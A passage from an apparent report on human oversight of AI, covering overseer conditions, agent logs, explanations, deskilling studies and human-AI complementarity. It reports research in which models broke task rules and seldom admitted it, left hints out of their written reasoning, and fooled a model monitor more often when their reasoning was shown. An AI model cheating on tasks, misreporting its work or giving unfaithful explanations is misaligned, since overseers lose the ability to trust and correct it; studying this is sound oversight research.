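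An invented example shows why the method matters. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 6. An agent that uses only the third fly also gets 6, but if it uses only the fifth, it gets 10. Copying one fly's data five times also hides the variation between flies, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light had a real effect or a few flies happened to be lively.

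If the team had looked only at the output, it would have met every condition except epistemic access. The researchers could reject the run, were paying attention and wanted to find faults. A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because a fly even closer to the average would still have passed.

### Are the four conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They also argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions.

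Every condition is necessary for reducing risk reliably. A reviewer who rejects outputs at random, without reading them, will catch a few errors, but this is luck and so not a counterexample. The conditions also apply to each risk separately. The racist admissions officer might still stop the software if it began rejecting every applicant, and so be a good safeguard against a malfunction despite being a danger to some of the applicants.

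An overseer who cares only about a bonus for finding errors is a harder case for the claim, because they may find as many errors as a conscientious colleague. The claim can still hold if the bonus gives the overseer a genuine intention to reduce the risk for as long as the bonus lasts. "Fitting intentions" then means trying to do the job properly, whatever the motive.

It is more doubtful that the four conditions are sufficient. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system and found two formally designated overseers and a risk of diffuse responsibility. Both overseers could have the power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions to stop an unfair rejection, yet each could assume that the other would do it. A radiologist who meets all four conditions can also miss a bleed.

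Sterz and colleagues could reply that neither hiring overseer knew the other had failed to act, and that the radiologist did not know about the bleed, so all three lacked epistemic access. But if any failure can count as a lack of sufficient knowledge or power, the claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict whether an arrangement will work. A hospital could make it testable by deciding in advance what is sufficient, such as ten minutes per scan and access to earlier images, but some overseers would then meet that standard and still miss bleeds.

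Sterz and colleagues accept that their terms are vague and consider this useful, since different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. They also say that effectiveness is a matter of degree, and leave open how much is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with an arrangement than for proving that it works. A broken button, a dull job, a conflict of duties and a missing record need different remedies. Training can't fix a broken button, for example, although it is the only one of the 16 influences they list that bears on all four conditions.

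They regard competence as a means of meeting the other conditions, not as a separate condition. A doctor who knows the disease well is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis, and one whose expertise fades may lose access to the facts needed to notice it.

### What two later lists add

For agents, Passi and Singh propose four components of oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation is seeing and interpreting what it does in a particular run, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. The biologists already knew the correct method for the fly task, but had to observe the agent's steps to discover that it had used another.

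Control means directing an agent, for example by restricting its tools and data or requiring confirmation before certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down its work, and it has to happen before errors compound. Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders emphasised intervention and sometimes control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh attribute this partly to convenience, since adding a confirmation prompt takes much less work than presenting an agent's actions in a form that users can follow.

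Gaube and colleagues build on the work of Sterz and colleagues by dividing the conditions into more practical questions. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can detect it and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Suppose a patient moved during a head scan, which makes the AI tool less reliable. If the movement isn't noted on the screen, the hospital would need to add that information. If it is noted in small print that the radiologist overlooks, the hospital would need to display it more prominently. The radiologist might also read the note without knowing that movement can cause the tool to miss a bleed, in which case the hospital would need to train its radiologists.

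Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers are capable of intervening and whether the intervention is feasible. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with other overseers, while feasibility includes time, effort and cost. A clinical lead may have full authority to suspend the head-scan tool but be reluctant to do so if the night shift cannot manage the extra work.

| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Gaube and colleagues |
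|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | Information that is available, detected and correctly interpreted |
| Power to change the outcome | Causal power | Control and intervention | Authority, skill and a feasible action |
| Control over one's own actions | Self-control | No separate component | Attention, as part of detection |
| The will to reduce harm | Fitting intentions | No separate component | Willingness, as part of capability |
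| Main addition | Bad motives and conflicting duties | Setting limits on an agent, and acting in time | Coordination between overseers, and the cost of acting |

All three lists require knowledge and power, but they differ in how much they include about the overseer as a person. Passi and Singh mostly discuss people who delegate their own work to an agent and want it done well, so motive is less of a concern there, but leaving it out would be a serious omission in an admissions office.

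### Complete logs and usable cues

An overseer with a complete record of what an agent did still has to find the important part. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied a team of five AI agents called Magentic-One. One agent planned and directed the work, and the others wrote code, ran it, read files and browsed the web. The researchers gave the team a trivia question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages and got the answer wrong. Their log was 7,230 words long, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

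Epperson and colleagues asked six people with computer science backgrounds to find the errors in this log and in a similar one about a baseball statistic. Participants had 15 minutes for each log and knew both the correct answer and the agents' wrong one. When they could edit a message and rerun the agents from that point, they still spent about 10 minutes reading before trying a change. Five of the six preferred the tool with the rerun feature to a reduced version without it, but they described the errors equally well with both.

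Eight other people were then told about the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded. The groups were very small, but the result illustrates why the lists separate knowledge from power, because most of these participants knew what had gone wrong and could not correct it. An ordinary user would know less, since nobody would have told them that the answer was wrong.

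Passi and Singh recommend that builders show overseers a few cues that help them recognise a failure while they can still act. Ryo uses one such cue in another fly task, where the agent labels each moment of a leg's movement as standing or swinging. He plots the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines do not alternate, Ryo knows that something has gone wrong without reading the agent's code.

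The plot does not expose every error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language that scientists often use, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs, the lines still alternate and the graph looks plausible.

Overseers therefore need both cues, which direct attention to failures that someone anticipated, and complete logs, which let investigators reconstruct failures that nobody anticipated, such as the use of one fly for the whole group. An organisation that discards its logs because nobody reads them will be unable to investigate a new kind of failure.

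When builders don't provide good cues, people improvise their own. Most of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Some instead treated an unusually long run or conversation as a warning sign. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things he had not asked for. When reviewing finished work, several developers relied on the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. This saves time, but it fails when an agent departs from a sound plan.

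### When explanations help

An explanation could spare the overseer from reading a long log, but the evidence that explanations improve oversight is mixed. In one study that Dhanorkar and colleagues review, people working with AI made better decisions when they were given counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different output. Another study found that people relied less on wrong outputs when the system expressed uncertainty in words. According to other research, people misinterpret explanations because of their own biases or superficial features of the text. Gaube and colleagues conclude that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

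The helpful explanations probably work because they prompt the overseer to check something. If a credit system shows that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £2,000 more, a loan officer can compare the income the system used with the payslip. A fluent paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile" gives the officer nothing to check, and may be persuasive enough that the officer ends the review.

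A language model's explanation of its own behaviour may also be incomplete or false. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and omitting a hint is not the same as inventing a reason. Exame also reports later research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were classified as faithful by other measures.

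Asking the model what it did is not a reliable check either. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, five leading models all broke the rules of their tasks to reach the goal, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the institute asked them about it, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. A model's visible reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

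Extra explanation can make a reviewer worse. In a simulation that Exame describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which another model had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the other model's full reasoning. The number of records and the cause of the decline are unknown. In other tests, seeing the reasoning helped monitors find problems they missed with the actions alone. The reviewer was also a model, so the result does not show how a person would respond, although a plausible excuse can persuade people too.

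Passi and Singh suggest linking explanations to the record of the work. A user could click on part of an output and see the steps and reasoning that produced it. In the fly task, a biologist who clicked on the group average might have seen that all of its data came from one fly. They have not tested this design, but it would at least let the overseer check the explanation against the agent's actions.

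### What overseers ask for

An overseer can have good information and working controls and still be too bored or confused to use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examined what oversight is like for the people who do it, through workshops with 12 experienced graders in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers, mostly doctoral students. All were aged 20 to 32, and none had used AI for grading before.

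Each group oversaw an AI system that had graded 41 answers to each of two exercises. Participants had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, even though their task was to oversee it. They later described this as inefficient, and some felt useless, bored or tired.

On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some of the answers, but which answers an overseer checks determines which errors they can find. Someone who checks only answers with full marks can find marks that are too high, but not marks that are too low. One participant who did this felt bad about only taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unjustly, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Some participants considered choosing the answers that were easiest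 or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant but is a poor way to find errors.

Participants wanted an oversight interface to give them a clear understanding of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully to the work, and contact with other people or with the AI. The designs they drew on paper included confidence scores, filters for unusual answers and reminders to take a break. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders, and another a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good.

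Two groups decided against an accept or reject button for each answer because they didn't want to slip back into grading everything. Answers then no longer wait for individual approval, so people move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Some participants also preferred not to correct marks directly, and one group proposed asking the AI to grade again with further instructions. This would give them less causal power but a clearer role. That is reasonable for exam marks that can wait a day, but a radiologist who finds a bleed needs to correct the report immediately.

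Faas and colleagues combined these requests with a theory of work design to produce twelve considerations for designers to weigh against each other. For example, giving overseers more freedom to choose a method can leave them unsure of their role, and a friendly AI character can make the work less lonely but encourage people to trust it too much.

The workshops do not show that these designs would improve oversight, because Faas and colleagues did not report how many grading errors participants caught, and nobody used the paper designs to oversee anything. The most useful finding is that people in all four groups slipped into regrading everything when their task was to check the AI's grading, and that participants were often unsure whether they should grade or oversee. Telling experts to oversee a task they used to do themselves may not be enough to change how they work.

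A better interface also cannot make up for an organisation that rewards the wrong behaviour. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage people to accept AI outputs quickly when they should examine them. Passi and Singh want deployers to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access to other systems, require it to repeat a task or contest its output. They also want oversight to be a recognised part of a person's job, with its own time and training, so that overseers do not take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

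## Keeping reviewers' judgement and skill in use

An overseer who is well trained at first may be much less capable a year later. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can cause this decline by removing the everyday work that prepares people for hard cases. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, and AI researchers still build on her argument.

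### How people lose the skills they need to take over

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so only when something has gone wrong.

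Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people most easily recall what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and a classroom course can't replace this. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do so and must act on very little information.

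Monitoring the computer is also hard, because operators must judge whether its decisions are acceptable when the company installed it to make certain decisions better than they can. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When Bainbridge was writing, the people who supervised automated plants had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the new systems depended on these people's manual skills, which later generations would not have. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

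This argument's points about memory and practice apply to someone who reviews loan applications, but the part about physical control does not. Bainbridge gave no estimate of how quickly people lose their skills, so a hospital can't use her argument to decide whether to worry after three months or ten years.

### An AI tool that got worse while doctors used it

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a tool starts to fail. Each of 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they actually set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block of ten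 recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its recommendation. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer meant rejecting its recommendation. Participants therefore caught only 58% of its errors.

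Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, unprompted, that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

The trial also tested a way to keep doctors' own judgement in use. Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues expected the first group to catch more errors, but in the last block that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the second group.

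The trial gives good reason to doubt that thinking first helped the doctors, but only weak evidence that it made them worse. The two groups did not differ significantly over the whole trial. The gap in one block was little more than one recording in ten and, given how much individual scores varied, could easily be chance.

Among participants who committed to an answer early, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly from block to block, so harder recordings or tiredness probably do not explain the decline. These participants had often formed a better answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the tool.

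Of the 48 participants described in the paper as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, though experience did not affect the results. Participants heard isolated recordings and couldn't examine a patient for other signs of an error. The tool also collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. Because the last block combined a useless AI with mismatched displays, the trial can't separate their effects. But participants had no patients waiting, so doctors at work might notice even less.

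### Why thinking first helps in some trials

Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing. It slows a decision down or changes the order of its steps so that people have to reason for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

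An early test with AI gave a more encouraging result. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, recognising the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

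When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who got the suggestion and explanation at once and 49% of those with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%). It seems to have led people to reject some good advice too, which offset the gain from rejecting bad advice.

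The kind of error may explain much of the difference between the two trials. If an AI system overlooks the bread in a photograph, a person can see it by looking at the plate. Listening again is less likely to settle whether a heart has a faint murmur. A doctor who has committed to "normal" and then learns that a highly rated system heard something abnormal has no new evidence for choosing between the two opinions, and having been made to form one first is not a reason to keep it.

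The two studies also made different comparisons. In the meal experiment, the people who did worst had seen an explanation with each suggestion, and an explanation can make a wrong suggestion more convincing. The heart-sound trial compared two groups that received the same recommendation, without an explanation, at different times. The heart-sound AI also got worse over time, while the simulated meal AI made errors at a steady rate.

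These explanations are plausible, but neither trial isolated them. An experiment could do so by keeping the task the same and varying only how easily people can check for errors. Until someone runs it, cognitive forcing looks most promising where the reviewer can compare the AI's output with something definite, such as a payslip or an invoice.

Users may also resist it. *An Experimental Comparison* notes that people often found the most effective interventions against overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. An organisation that adds such a step should expect some employees to look for ways around it, as many developers did with permission prompts.

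### Lost skill, missing skill and less effort

Suppose three endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, each miss a growth while their AI tool is switched off. The first used to find such growths easily but is out of practice. The second trained with the tool always on and never learned to find them. The third still has the skill but has got used to looking less carefully.

A doctor who is out of practice needs practice, one who never learned the skill needs teaching, and one who is careless may improve as soon as someone measures the results. A hospital cannot tell which of these problems it has from a fall in unaided performance alone. The speed of recovery is a clue, because effort can return in a day while a lost skill takes longer.

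The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for finding polyps, then used it on some days and not others, at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before and after the tool's introduction. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

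The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer for reasons other than age and sex. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those early rates were unusually high by chance. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

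Another result in the study also suggests that the patients or the workload may have changed. With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but if the tool helps at all, the rate should have risen unless something else had changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would mean their effort declines more than their ability. This explanation fits the timing better than a loss of skill does, since these endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average and three months is a short time to lose the skill they had built up.

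A later study did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. None of these changes was significant. The Polish figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%. For the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in this group, though the studies used different tools and counted different things.

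The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% after they lost the tool, but once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination, it was about the same as before they had AI. AI had helped them find more polyps while they used it but had not taught them to do so without it. This result is less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of six endoscopists, reported that training with AI improved later performance.

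The evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill in the first place is clearer in programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish the task significantly faster. None of the engineers had known the library before, so they had no skill with it to lose. A quiz soon after a single task is weak evidence of what engineers would know after months of work, but this one covered the kind of knowledge someone needs to review an agent's code.

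How the engineers used the AI seems to have affected how much they learned. Screen recordings showed that those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn it, while those who delegated the work learned less. The engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it, mostly among people who had asked for explanations. AI help therefore does not always prevent learning, and an organisation that trains new reviewers has some influence over how they use it.

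A manager may not notice in time that reviewers are losing skill, because their work looks fine while they are using the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants' results with AI systematically overstated how well they later did without it. When working alone afterwards, people who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

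### Remedies, and what they cost

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve plans because the writing is fluent, training may favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which give the next reviewer even less reason to think. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

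Their position paper collects possible remedies, some from earlier research and some new. At the moment of decision, a reviewer could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation or, when the stakes are high, answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Over weeks and months, organisations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training.

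Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these remedies themselves, and the evidence from others is uneven:

- Recording a view first is the best-tested remedy, with the mixed results described above.
- The 30-second wait was one of three forms of forcing in the meal experiment, and did about as well as the other two.
- Making people reflect on their own thinking has some support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback of this kind made people hand less of their thinking to AI assistants, which is not the same as catching more errors.
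- Breaks should help reviewers whose detection falls over a long session, but they would not restore a skill that someone has lost or never had.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge also suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. The Polish centres unintentionally did something similar. They switched the AI off on random days, so their endoscopists did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without it, and detection had fallen in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, even this much unaided work didn't prevent it. If something else did, the study gives no reason to think that these doctors needed more practice. In either case, practice may need feedback to be useful. An endoscopist who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out that day, whereas a simulator can show the error immediately.

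Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much time their remedies would take. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who handles 120 cases a day at three minutes each, a 30-second wait before each recommendation would take up to an hour a day. Spending 20 seconds writing down a reason for every case would take 40 minutes, or four minutes if limited to the 12 most consequential cases. Working through six cases without AI, at ten minutes each, would take an hour and leave time for 100 ordinary reviews.

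These drawbacks favour asking for reasons only when the stakes are high. A reviewer who has to write 120 reasons a day will soon start reusing a stock phrase, much as the operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without reading it. Unaided practice takes a lot of time at any frequency, and managers will be tempted to cancel it in a busy week unless someone has set aside time for it.

Some organisations might prefer to watch for signs that reviewers' judgement is declining and act only when they appear. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times drop while approval rates stay the same, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information as the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. The tracking could also stop working once reviewers know about it, because they can leave a request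 open without reading it.

### If AI keeps improving, which skills still matter?

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a worry that AI is different from earlier tools, because it increasingly does the judging, interpreting and communicating that make up clinical expertise. One could reply that people have always given up skills when tools made them unnecessary. The paper accepts that earlier fears of this kind proved unfounded, because educators protected the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning.

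Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan. This difference makes agents harder to oversee, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

The heart-sound trial supports both sides. When the AI was working well, participants lowered accuracy from the 90% it would have achieved alone to 81%. When it failed completely, they raised accuracy from zero to 58%. If those were the only two states, the AI alone would be more accurate overall unless it failed completely more than about 13% of the time. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed so often. Anyone defending doctors' diagnostic skill therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on average accuracy.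 For example, a short period of total failure can harm many patients at once, and a doctor who can examine the patient knows more than the participants did.

Whether people still need a skill also depends on what happens when the system stops. Bainbridge pointed out that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it can shut down automatically, and nobody has to be ready to take over. A lender whose credit tool fails can usually delay its decisions for a day, so it may reasonably let some of its employees' skills fade, provided that someone notices the failure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to notice failures, using software that tracks shifts in a tool's results across many patients.

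If the AI display goes blank halfway through an examination, the endoscopist can't wait for a repair and has to find the remaining polyps unaided. A hospital that wants to rely on its endoscopists to do this needs to keep them in practice.

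## When people and AI together do better than either alone

Keeping people in practice takes time and money, which is easier to justify if they add something the AI lacks. Engineers have been trying to identify that contribution since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that compared the strengths of people and machines.

### Fitts's list and its critics

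*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the report's 11 statements. According to six of them, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what was relevant, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. According to the other five, machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest.

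Such lists go out of date. Fitts's group warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the same statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online. Respondents thought machines had already overtaken people in detection, perception and long-term memory, which are half the abilities the list credits to humans. The survey measured opinion and predates today's language models, which also improvise and generalise from examples.

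The title of *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) mocks the formula "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argue that updating the list isn't enough, because automation changes how people work. A designer can't hand one task to a machine and expect people to do the others as before. For example, the radiologist spends less time on head scans that the tool doesn't flag, although nobody gave the tool the job of clearing them. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

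De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough approximation of the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. But when the machine is better on average, comparing averages isn't enough to decide whether to keep a person involved, because someone who makes more errors than the machine may still be right in some of the cases it gets wrong.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

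*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual test for complementarity, which is that the team's error on a set of cases must be lower than both the person's alone and the AI's alone. If the team does better than the person but worse than the AI, the organisation has lost accuracy by involving the person.

When a question has many possible answers, a team can reach one that neither member first proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out. Yes-or-no questions are simpler. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and that their errors are independent, so that a question which defeats one is no more likely than any other to defeat the other. Out of 100 questions, on average:

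- both are right on 72 (0.8 × 0.9)
- only the AI is right on 18 (0.2 × 0.9)
- only the person is right on 8 (0.8 × 0.1)
- both are wrong on 2 (0.2 × 0.1).

When the person and the AI agree, the team gives their shared answer. They disagree on 26 questions. If the team picks the right side in a share *s* of these, its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26*s*. Choosing by coin flip makes *s* 50% and gives the team 85%, which is better than the person but worse than the AI. To beat the AI's 90%, the team needs *s* to be above 69%, the share it would get by always siding with the AI. The AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and the person in the other eight, so the person helps only if they correctly overrule the AI more times than they wrongly overrule it.

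A team that settled every disagreement correctly would be right 98% of the time. That maximum is lower if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same questions, as they might if blurred images mislead both. In this table, the person is still right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, but the overlap between their errors varies.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions they disagree on | Highest possible team accuracy | Share of disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the AI |
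|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 98% | 69% |
| 6% | 18% | 94% | 78% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, the person is wrong whenever the AI is, so consulting the person can't improve on the AI. Greater overlap in their errors lowers the ceiling and makes it harder for the pair to match the AI alone, because the AI is right in a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

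People and AI models often get the same questions wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other things. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong. That share would have been about 15% if their errors had been independent, and it was probably lower in part because some questions were hard for everyone. Even a method that always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have scored only about 78%.

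The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who reviews yes-or-no outputs. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes one error for every nine correct outputs, so the overseer raises accuracy only if their detection rate is more than nine times their false alarm rate. Someone who catches 60% of the errors lowers accuracy if they reject more than 6.7% of the correct outputs. If the AI improves to 99%, the detection rate has to be more than 99 times the false alarm rate. Even an overseer who caught every error would lower accuracy if they rejected slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs.

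*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the conditions for complementarity more generally. It shows that complementarity depends on whether the person or the AI can identify and correct the other's errors. It also cites an earlier theorem that a team generally can't achieve complementarity with a rule based only on each side's overall accuracy. The team also needs some information about the particular case. In the example above, a rule based only on overall accuracy would always choose the AI's answer and score 90%.

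Seven clinical case studies by Campagner and colleagues suggest that a very accurate AI can make it harder for a team to do better than both its members. When the AI is much stronger, people intervene less and miss corrections they could have made. They call this the "dominance trap". However, they found that a team can still outperform both its members despite some automation bias, provided that the person and the AI make different errors.

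### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

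On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23. Results varied widely. When the task was to choose between set options, the team did worse than its stronger member by 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the team did better by 0.19, though this gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance. Which member was stronger alone mattered more than the type of task. Teams did better than the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

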